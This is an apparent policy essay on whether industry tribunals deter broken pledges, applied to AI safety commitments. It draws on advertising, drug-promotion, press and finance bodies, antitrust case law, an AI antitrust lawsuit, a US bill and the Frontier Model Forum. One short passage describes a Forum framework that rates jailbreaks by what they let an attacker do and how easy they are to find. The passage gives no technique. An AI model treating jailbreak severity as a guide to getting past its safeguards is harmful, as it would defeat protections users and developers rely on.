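Nearly all the published figures come from the bodies themselves. *‘Impactful meaningful self-regulation’* (NutraIngredients-USA, 2016) repeats an estimate by the National Advertising Division (NAD). A later estimate comes from Engle, an executive at NAD's parent organisation, in *How National Advertising Division has increased trust in dietary supplement advertising* (2023). The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) reports its figures in ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* and in its own *Performance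 against our 2025 objectives*. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) gives its figure in its *Annual Report 2025*.

| Body | Period | Figure | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 2016 | "More than 90%" of companies comply | Not stated |
| NAD, its appeal board and a sister body for direct selling | 2023 | About 95% compliance with decisions | Not stated |
| ASA | January to June 2024 | 92% enforced | Formal investigations, number not stated |
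| ASA | 2025 | 96% enforced, against a target of 97% | Formal investigations, number not stated; the ASA published 298 rulings that year |
| PMCPA | Complaints received in 2024 | 98% accepted, or upheld on appeal | 1,000 rulings |
| Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) | 2025 | 68% ended favourably for the complainant | 364 investigated complaints |

Only the NAD and ASA figures measure whether companies comply with rulings. The PMCPA's 98% is the share of its panel's rulings that were not overturned on appeal, including those in the company's favour. Companies rarely appeal, but they won on 18 of the 35 rulings they contested. IPSO's 68% includes settlements, so it measures how complainants fared rather than whether the newspaper changed its behaviour.

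NAD's referrals to government offer a rough check on its estimates. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists nine referrals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), equal to 7% of the 128 cases NAD closed that year. In 2025 the share was 8%. Neither figure is a true rate of disobedience, because the totals include cases that the advertiser won.

Referrals averaged 12 a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, a drop that BBB National Programs called "a positive sign". In 2025 they rose back to 12. Four of those came from compliance cases, up from one in 2024. In these cases, NAD checks whether a company has followed an earlier decision.

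### Obeying a ruling and keeping the rules

A company can comply with every ruling against it and still break the rules often. The high compliance figures also depend partly on which companies get as far as a ruling. Alexander Goldman, an attorney at NAD, wrote for BBB National Programs in 2019 that about two-thirds of the advertisers NAD had recently referred to government had never taken part in an NAD case before. Companies largely choose whether to take part, so compliance among those that do is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

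Companies' promises to comply are also checked unevenly. In 2025, 23 of NAD's 24 compliance cases followed challenges by competitors, according to BBB National Programs' case table, although NAD's own monitoring produces about a fifth of its cases overall. A company with no rival watching it was much less likely to face a second case.

The promise may also require no change in what the company does by the time the company makes it, because the PMCPA took an average of 52 weeks to complete cases it received in 2024.

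The ASA is unusual in also using its scanning software to measure how many advertisements break the rules. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* describes a study of 50,000 pieces of content from 390 influencers on Instagram and TikTok. About 57% of the influencers' advertisements were properly labelled as advertisements, 9% had an unclear label and 34% had none. More than two in five of these advertisements therefore broke a basic rule, in a year when the ASA enforced 96% of its formal investigations.

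That was still a large improvement on 2021, when the figure for proper labels was 35%. The earlier study covered only Instagram, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. The ASA's rulings were also just one of several possible causes of the improvement.

Alcohol advertising looked much better. Of nearly 6,000 advertisements that the ASA collected in early 2025, 96% appeared to follow the rules, though 48% of the advertisements for alcohol-free products that it assessed raised possible problems. The 96% figure happens to match the ASA's enforcement rate, but it measures how an industry behaves when nobody has complained, which is much closer to what the public wants to know.

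The ASA's best example of rulings that may have changed a whole sector is airlines. After ruling against several of them, the ASA monitored 140,000 advertisements in April 2024 and found only five that did not comply, according to Gordons LLP's *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025). This would be much stronger evidence with a count from before the rulings.

For newspapers, sources differ on the number of repeat breaches. IPSO's annual report records six breaches by the *Express* in 2025, while Press Gazette counted 12 by using the dates on which IPSO published its decisions. Across all titles, IPSO upheld almost the same number of complaints in 2025 as in 2023. That does not suggest improvement, but the number also depends on which complaints IPSO chooses to investigate. The Press Recognition Panel concluded that IPSO does not effectively deter serious or repeated misconduct.

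### Drug promotion in Britain and Sweden

*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) is the most detailed independent study of an industry tribunal's caseload. It covers every complaint and ruling from 2004 to 2012 at the PMCPA and its industry-run Swedish equivalents.

| | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 (about 66 a year) | 536 (about 60 a year) |
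| Cases the bodies treated as particularly serious | 100 | 101 |
| Cases that began with the body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Average charges per year, 2009 to 2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

The British charges came to about €51 for every €1 million of sales. Zetterqvist and colleagues calculated that the US Justice Department recovered 0.8% of prescription drug sales through whistleblower lawsuits over roughly the same years, more than 150 times the British share. The British share was low because the PMCPA's rules required very little, not because the PMCPA failed to collect it.

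In 33 of the British cases, the PMCPA found that a company had breached an undertaking, a promise it had made after an earlier ruling. In Sweden, Bayer kept claiming that its erectile dysfunction drug Levitra worked rapidly, despite three successive rulings.

Seven companies committed more than ten serious breaches each across the two countries. The PMCPA found that five of them (AstraZeneca, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk and Pfizer) were among 12 companies that had discredited the industry in cases from 2024, after Novo Nordisk's suspension had shown how severe the sanctions could be. Large companies run more promotions and so have more chances to break the code, but more than a decade of further rulings had not prevented these findings against the five.

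The number of breaches fell in both countries during the study. In Sweden it fell by 23%, but the amount of promotional material companies submitted for monitoring fell by 41%, so there were about 30% more breaches per item submitted at the end than at the start. The researchers did not test this pattern statistically.

The study concluded that self-regulation had not deterred companies enough. That conclusion is reasonable within limits, since companies kept breaking rules they had agreed to. However, the study has no comparison group of similar companies without a tribunal, so it cannot show how many breaches the tribunal prevented. It also misses breaches that nobody reported and disputes that companies settled between themselves.

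### A code without sanctions

A well-known study of the chemical industry has a comparison group, but it tests the effect of belonging to a programme, not the effect of rulings. American chemical companies launched the programme, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required members to follow codes on pollution and safety. At first the programme had no outside auditors and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

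*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used US government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than the others, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox argued that companies could join to benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for.

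Later research supported that finding but also identified a benefit of membership. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied individual plants and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. In a companion paper, however, they found that membership made industrial accidents much less likely.

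One plausible explanation is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Membership may therefore help companies do what is already in their interest. In AI, guarding a model's weights protects the developer's own property, but delaying a launch to finish safety tests mostly costs it money. A shared code without sanctions would probably do more to help companies keep the first kind of pledge than the second.

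The chemical association has since made outside certification a condition of membership, so these results don't describe the current programme. They are a better guide to pledges like the White House commitments, which companies could sign without any body to rule on whether they kept them.

### Financial advisers who find new jobs

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied individuals rather than companies, using FINRA's BrokerCheck records on all registered American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which included customer disputes settled with a payment, sanctions from regulators and dismissals after allegations.

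About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. Of those, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that paid less and employed more people with similar records. Advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

So employers did punish misconduct, but other employers then undid part of the punishment. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms can hire such advisers because their customers are less likely to check a record. This finding covers the whole labour market, in which FINRA's rulings are only one influence. A person FINRA had permanently barred could not have taken one of those new jobs at a brokerage.

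### When does a breach pay?

Economists usually treat deterrence as a calculation, following Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the cost of the punishment multiplied by the chance of being punished. That chance depends on every step from somebody noticing the breach to a panel ruling against the company.

Suppose an AI developer can gain $100 million by skipping a promised set of tests and launching a month early. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a tribunal will find out and rule against it, and the tribunal can fine it $10 million. The expected fine is $1 million, one hundredth of the gain. To deter the breach with a fine alone, the tribunal would need to charge $1 billion.

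Now suppose an adverse ruling would also drive away customers worth $200 million and create a 50% chance that a large buyer would refuse to use the developer's models, at a cost of $1 billion.

| Consequence of an adverse ruling | Average cost if the developer loses | Expected cost with a 10% chance of losing | Expected cost with a 20% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $10 million | $1 million | $2 million |
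| Lost customers | $200 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Loss of access to a large buyer | $500 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Total | $710 million | $71 million | $142 million |

With a 10% chance of losing, the breach is still profitable, because the expected cost of $71 million is less than the $100 million gain. With a 20% chance, it is not. Doubling the chance of losing would have had almost no effect if the fine were the only penalty. A tribunal will deter very little unless it can both detect breaches and impose substantial penalties.

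Real companies do not know these numbers and may overestimate or underestimate them. A vague pledge lowers the chance of losing because a panel may accept the developer's reading. A penalty also has little effect on a company that does not think it is breaking the rule. OpenAI, for example, may have believed that its safety framework did not require the disputed safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex.

The calculation also leaves out the harm a dangerous model could do to everyone else, which could be far larger than the penalty or the developer's gain. A penalty of $142 million would deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million, but not one that stood to gain $200 million.

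### Which features go with better conduct?

None of these studies compares an industry that has a tribunal with a similar one that doesn't, so they can't isolate the effect of rulings. The drug study comes closest to testing different features of a tribunal, because Britain and Sweden designed theirs differently. Sweden did far more monitoring and charged companies more relative to their sales. Britain relied more on publicity and embarrassment, while the Swedish bodies never ordered a company to publish a correction.

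The Swedish and British systems nevertheless found similar numbers of breaches, and each treated just under a fifth of them as particularly serious. Sweden has less than a sixth of Britain's population, so its higher number of breaches per person could mean that its companies behaved worse or that its monitors caught more. Monitoring produced 44 of the 101 serious Swedish cases, so the second explanation is at least partly right. Outside detection clearly exposes more misconduct. It is harder to establish whether it also reduces misconduct, but proper labelling by influencers rose while the ASA was monitoring them, which is consistent with a reduction.

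Publicity gives customers useful information, whether or not it deters misconduct. Brokers can ask arbitrators to remove customer complaints from their public records. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who succeeded were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The deleted complaints would evidently have helped customers judge the risk of hiring those brokers.

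Exclusion works only where the tribunal has authority. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* that some advisers with bad records left FINRA's jurisdiction and kept working under other regulators, for example by selling insurance. An AI developer shut out of one cloud service or one country's government contracts might similarly find customers elsewhere.

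The evidence on what happens after NAD refers a case to the FTC is fairly encouraging, though it also comes from an interested party. Goldman, in the article for BBB National Programs, counted 38 referrals that the FTC had closed from 2015 to 2018. In 27 of them, the advertiser either returned to NAD or changed its advertising. The FTC took no action in eight and investigated the other three before closing them. Goldman left out referrals that were still open, which would tend to be the difficult ones.

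Some companies gave in within weeks of a referral, but Coorga Nutraceuticals, which advertised a supplement to eliminate grey hair, went to court. NAD referred the company to the FTC in December 2013, and the case ended in September 2016 with court orders and a payment of $391,335.

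## Does competition law let rivals judge one another?

Competition law lets companies set up a panel to judge one another, but it limits how they can punish a company the panel rules against. Publishing a reasoned finding is usually legally safe, but agreeing to cut a rival off from customers or supplies usually isn't, unless a statute allows it. The companies are therefore most likely to be sued if they use the penalties that would deter a rival most.

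### When a tribunal is an unlawful agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust (competition) law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Members of a voluntary tribunal agree to follow a code and accept its rulings, so if they compete, rivals have agreed on how each may do business. Anyone whose business or property suffers from an unlawful agreement can sue for three times the loss, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest cases as crimes.

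Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements among competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, and these include agreements to limit output. A developer's output includes its new models, so an agreement to delay a release looks like a limit on output.

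The automatic rule has exceptions. Felstead quotes the rule as the Supreme Court stated it in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Court did not apply the rule in that case, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. Instead, it weighed the effects of the limits and still struck them down.

### Boycotts and private courts

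The closest precedent for an industry tribunal is the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of American dressmakers that tried in the 1930s to stop cheap copies of its members' designs. Its members, who made more than 60% of the expensive dresses on the market, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy, heard appeals and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop.

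In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against the Guild. The Guild had wanted to prove that copying was harmful, but the Court held that this would not have justified the boycott, even if copying had been unlawful. The Court objected that the Guild had set up "extra-judicial tribunals for determination and punishment of violations". The Guild lost even though it had a code, a panel and an appeal, which are most of the parts of a complete tribunal.

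*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned a body with better authority. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, traded with members of the Exchange over private telephone wires. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The Exchange had a duty under federal law to regulate its members, which might have justified the order, but it lost because it had denied Silver notice, reasons and a chance to reply.

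In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that a fair hearing does not make a boycott lawful and that an unfair one does not make every expulsion unlawful, though lawyers could have read *Silver* to say either. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices as members, but it lost its share of the profits. The Court held that judges should not automatically condemn such an expulsion unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. But if an agreement was illegal per se, the Court said, "no amount of procedural protection would save it".

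If an AI body expelled a member, a court or regulator would therefore ask whether expulsion kept the member from competing before examining the body's procedure. Losing a seat at safety meetings probably wouldn't stop a developer from competing, but it might if large customers bought only from members.

### Safety as a justification

Developers would probably argue that a tribunal makes AI safer, but American courts may not accept that as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. As Felstead recounts, the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

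The ruling does leave some room for a tribunal, because the Court accepted that professional rules can promote competition. Customers can choose between developers more easily if they know which ones keep their promises. A panel that exposes broken safety pledges could defend its work on those grounds, whereas developers who agreed to slow down together would have to argue that competition itself is dangerous.

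*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a genuine safety code can be used against a competitor. The Society's boiler code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, and Hydrolevel had begun selling a rival version with a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the committee on that part of the code. He helped draft a question to the committee about time delays, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply that cast doubt on them. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

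The Supreme Court held the Society liable by six votes to three, although the Society had gained nothing from the scheme. One company had influenced how the committee interpreted the code, without any change to the code's wording. A panel in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would also be interpreting a text. If an executive from a rival developer could write the panel's interpretation of OpenAI's safety framework, the panel would be open to the same abuse.

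### The European test

European courts have been more willing to accept aims other than competition. In 1999 the long-distance swimmers David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen tested positive for the steroid nandrolone at a World Cup race. They served two-year bans and complained that the anti-doping rules broke EU competition law. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that sporting rules have no general immunity, but that a rule limiting people's freedom to compete can be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim and its restrictions are inherent in that aim and proportionate to it. The swimmers lost because they had not shown that the drug threshold was too strict.

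The court narrowed that defence in December 2023, in a case against the International Skating Union. The Union had threatened skaters with bans, at one time for life, if they took part in events it had not authorised. Two Dutch speed skaters complained after the rules kept them out of a planned event in Dubai. The court objected that the Union, which had its own commercial interest in events, could refuse rivals' events without clear, objective criteria. It treated the rules as having an anticompetitive object and held that the *Meca-Medina* defence does not cover such rules. An organisation can defend them only by proving benefits that meet the EU treaty's separate conditions for an exemption.

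An AI tribunal with published criteria for sanctions would have a reasonable chance of surviving a competition challenge under *Meca-Medina*. If a few large developers could decide case by case whether a newcomer's model was safe enough to sell, the tribunal would look much more like the Skating Union.

### A safer design

None of these cases gives a formula that guarantees immunity, but together they suggest how to lower the risk.

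- The code should be objective and in force before the conduct in question, so that the panel cannot invent a rule to suit a case. The Skating Union had too much discretion.
- Any developer that meets published conditions should be able to join. *Northwest* makes this more important as membership becomes more valuable.
- Judges should have no stake in the result. *Hydrolevel* is a reason to keep rivals' employees away from interpretations as well as final votes.
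- The accused company should get notice of the case, a chance to reply and written reasons, none of which Silver received.
- An appeal should go to different people, and the members should keep their right to go to court.
- Members should not discuss prices or output. In AI, the second subject includes launch dates, training plans and orders for chips, all of which could appear in the evidence. The panel's own staff should therefore receive it, and give competitors at most a summary, as the National Advertising Division does with trade secrets.
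- A sanction should go no further than the breach requires. A late model card might justify a published finding, but not a ban on selling the model.

Judging each developer against its own safety framework is also legally safer than judging all developers against a common limit on what they may release, because each company stays free to set its own policy. Competition law therefore pushes the industry towards the weaker kind of code, under which a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

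### From a published finding to a denial of computing power

| Sanction | What the members agree to | Main danger | Risk without a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Publication of the ruling | A biased reading that a rival uses to win customers | Low |
| Fine | Payment if they lose | A penalty for releasing models, which works as a limit on output | Low to moderate |
| Suspension | Exclusion of the loser from the body | Membership that a company needs in order to sell | Low at first, higher as membership gains value |
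| Agreed denial of computing power | Refusal to supply the loser | Removal of a competitor from the market | Very high |

In 1989, a federal appeals court ruled against surgeons who had sued the American Academy of Ophthalmology over its published opinion of an eye operation they performed. The Academy had called the operation experimental and urged doctors and patients to be cautious. The surgeons lost because the Academy had not stopped anyone from performing the operation or punished members who did. The judges observed that antitrust law does not oblige a competitor to "praise your product".

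The legal risk of a fine depends on how the members design it. A fixed sum for failing to publish a test report encourages a developer to publish. A charge of $20 million for every week a model stays on sale encourages it to withdraw the model, and a court could treat such a charge as an agreement on output. Novo Nordisk's two-year suspension from its trade association is a fairly safe example of the third sanction, since the company went on selling medicines throughout.

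Denying a developer computing power would resemble the Guild's boycott. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that many developers depend on, and they also develop their own models. If they agreed to refuse service to a developer that had lost its case, they would be withholding something it needs to compete. A cloud provider could still drop a customer under its own terms of service if it made the decision alone.

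An order to delay a model falls between these cases. Felstead discusses Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause similar models until they have dealt with the danger. A purely voluntary pause raises little concern, since Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pact could be illegal per se. Felstead finds it easier to defend a middle version, in which each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

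He also notes that commitment, checking and penalties for defectors make a pause more likely to hold, but help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The consumers pay for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

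Stan (2026) describes the complaint in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They rely mainly on these events:

- On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
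- Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in public the same day, in what the plaintiffs treat as agreement.
- Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
- A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for some weeks.

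The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual responsibility with a collective agreement. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress for an exemption. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The subscribers may find it hardest to prove that the companies agreed to anything definite. A company can endorse an essay without promising to delay a model, and Altman's remark about not waiting could mean that OpenAI would act alone. Lehane's statement is better evidence, but the companies could have spent those weeks discussing how to test models rather than when to release them. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, for example by getting a better model later than they otherwise would have.

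The complaint would be much weaker against a tribunal that only published findings on past promises. Anyone founding such a tribunal should still worry, because the plaintiffs, according to Stan, present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to discuss legal doubts with the authorities in private before announcing a plan.

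### The Banks and Schiff bill

Two months before the lawsuit, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would protect some of this cooperation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against foreign adversaries, including their "distillation attacks", which copy a model's abilities by querying it on a large scale. But the text of the bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is much broader.

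The proposal would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the restriction. The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over a model, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such harm.

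Either kind of cooperation would have to serve a security purpose almost exclusively. If sued, a company would have to prove this and its good faith on the balance of probabilities. The exemption would therefore help a company win a lawsuit, but not necessarily spare it the expense of one.

The companies would not need the Justice Department's approval or have to wait for a reply. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase the security risks overall. The bill would exempt the notices from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would not see them. That secrecy makes sense for the details of a security flaw, but it would also keep customers from learning that their suppliers had agreed to hold back a product.

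The bill states that the exemption for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets or sharing data on prices and costs. It does not repeat these exclusions for agreements to delay or limit AI, where the risk of collusion is greater. The requirement that the purpose be almost entirely security should rule out most abuses, but a court would have to infer those exclusions.

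The bill would cover only part of a tribunal's work. Developers could probably give a panel evidence about a dangerous capability. A general promise to obey the panel's future orders would be harder to cover, since nobody could describe the specific risk and restriction in advance. The companies might have to send a new notice for each order. Complaints about late model cards often wouldn't involve a listed risk.

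Senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

### Is the request for an exemption a ruse?

The developers' best argument is that a company that pauses by itself loses ground to less careful rivals, while one that pauses with others may face years of litigation. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even cooperation that clearly does good. Even a small chance of triple damages may lead a company's lawyers to advise against cooperating.

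In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington", so in their view the talks need not wait for an exemption. In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a small one out of business, and an exemption would also let them coordinate. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

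Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The suspicion is much more persuasive against the broad exemption than against the narrow waiver.

"Ruse" is still a claim about motive, which is hard to prove, and a company can want both a safer industry and fewer competitors. Asking what existing law allows is easier. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. His view fits the cases on published opinions and fair procedure. A tribunal that judged past promises and published its findings would probably not need an exemption, but joint delays and refusals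 to supply probably would. Mistakenly exempting those could also harm customers the most.

### Permission without a new exemption

The Justice Department can use a business review letter to tell a company or group whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cybersecurity. The founders of an AI tribunal could submit their code, rules on evidence and list of sanctions for the same kind of review. A senior American enforcer said in September that officials needed to know more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether any were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

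A favourable letter would not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or foreign authorities, so it could not have prevented a lawsuit like *Buist*. The Department can also change its mind. The letter would be most useful for a tribunal with modest powers, which already faces little risk.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. Before an agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials also supervise the companies' meetings. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

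Thomas suggests that the president could use the Act to sponsor an early version of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI, which would draft testing guidelines for a government body to approve. He still thinks a full SRO would need a statute with its own antitrust exception, since a voluntary agreement cannot compel developers to join. Unlike FINRA, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no such statute.

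An agreement under the Act would also need the president's support. In September, Donald Trump rejected the developers' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

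## Why has the Frontier Model Forum not judged its members?

The Frontier Model Forum has published no ruling on whether a member kept a safety pledge. Its founders set it up to support research and share information, and no government has threatened to regulate them unless they add a tribunal. The members also control the Forum, and fear of lawsuits gives them another reason not to change it.

### What the Forum does

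Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they accepted the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company, most of whom work in policy or public affairs.

The Frontier Model Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the American tax category for trade associations. The Forum's *Our mission* says that members' fees fund it and that it does not lobby, though it comments on draft government standards. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. IPSO, the British press tribunal, runs on only slightly more, so the Forum could afford a small complaints panel.

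The Forum's stated purposes are to identify good safety practices, advance research and help companies, governments and researchers share information. It has published briefs and technical reports on how to write a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors. It also manages a $12 million research fund, which paid for a test of whether AI models can help solve practical problems in virus research.

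In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement encourages candour, but companies might share less if the Forum could use what they disclosed against them.

The Forum has recently begun to rate one kind of safety failure, the jailbreak, which is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a common scale based on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do and how easy it is to find and use. Two companies could use the scale to agree that a jailbreak was serious, but it does not address whether the developer broke a promise by releasing the model.

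### Conditions for joining, but no complaints procedure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets conditions that look a little like a code. A company must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models. It must also show that it has safety reviews able to delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

These conditions test whether a company has guidelines and reviews, not whether it follows them. A member that published a safety framework and then ignored it would still meet the publication requirement as written. The Forum's published conditions and annual report describe no way to complain about a member, and no panel, findings or sanctions. Its bylaws may let the board expel a member, as trade associations' bylaws often do, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

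The founders promised some outside influence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* said in 2023 that an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" would help guide its strategy. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

No other AI industry body appears to have ruled on a safety pledge either. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, mainly publishes guidance. Companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to promote safety and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

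### Do Forum members keep more of their promises?

The Forum's defenders could argue that it improves its members' conduct without judging them. When Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, the six Forum members took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten.

One of the 30 indicators was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and companies earned it largely by being in the Frontier Model Forum. That indicator accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points in that gap.

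Selection probably explains much more. The Forum admits companies that build frontier models and already publish safety documents, and the study scored companies on their published documents. All six members also signed the commitments in the first round, in July 2023. Inflection, which scored 37%, was the only first-round signatory that never joined the Forum, and one company is too few to separate the effect of joining from the effect of signing early. Some later signatories barely develop models of their own, so promises about protecting model weights made little sense for them.

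Wang and colleagues suggest that membership could have helped companies through the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. But the Forum launched that series in April 2025, and the study counted only evidence from before the end of 2024. The Forum's earlier briefs might have helped, but researchers would need scores for the same companies before and after they joined to find out.

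The study also gives two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%, because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. Switching between the two scores changes the non-members' overall average by only about one point.

Disclosure across the industry has since worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that earlier gains in transparency had reversed, although it also added new questions and companies.

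### Purpose and the missing code

The simplest explanation for the lack of rulings is that the Forum was never set up to judge its members. Its publications, budget and information-sharing agreement are consistent with this. But that doesn't explain why the founders, who decided what the Forum would do, left judging out. A trade association can also add a tribunal later, as the British drug industry's association did when it set up the PMCPA.

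The lack of a common code is a better explanation. Each member writes its own safety framework, so a panel would have to apply six different documents. The members also disagree about what the law should require. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

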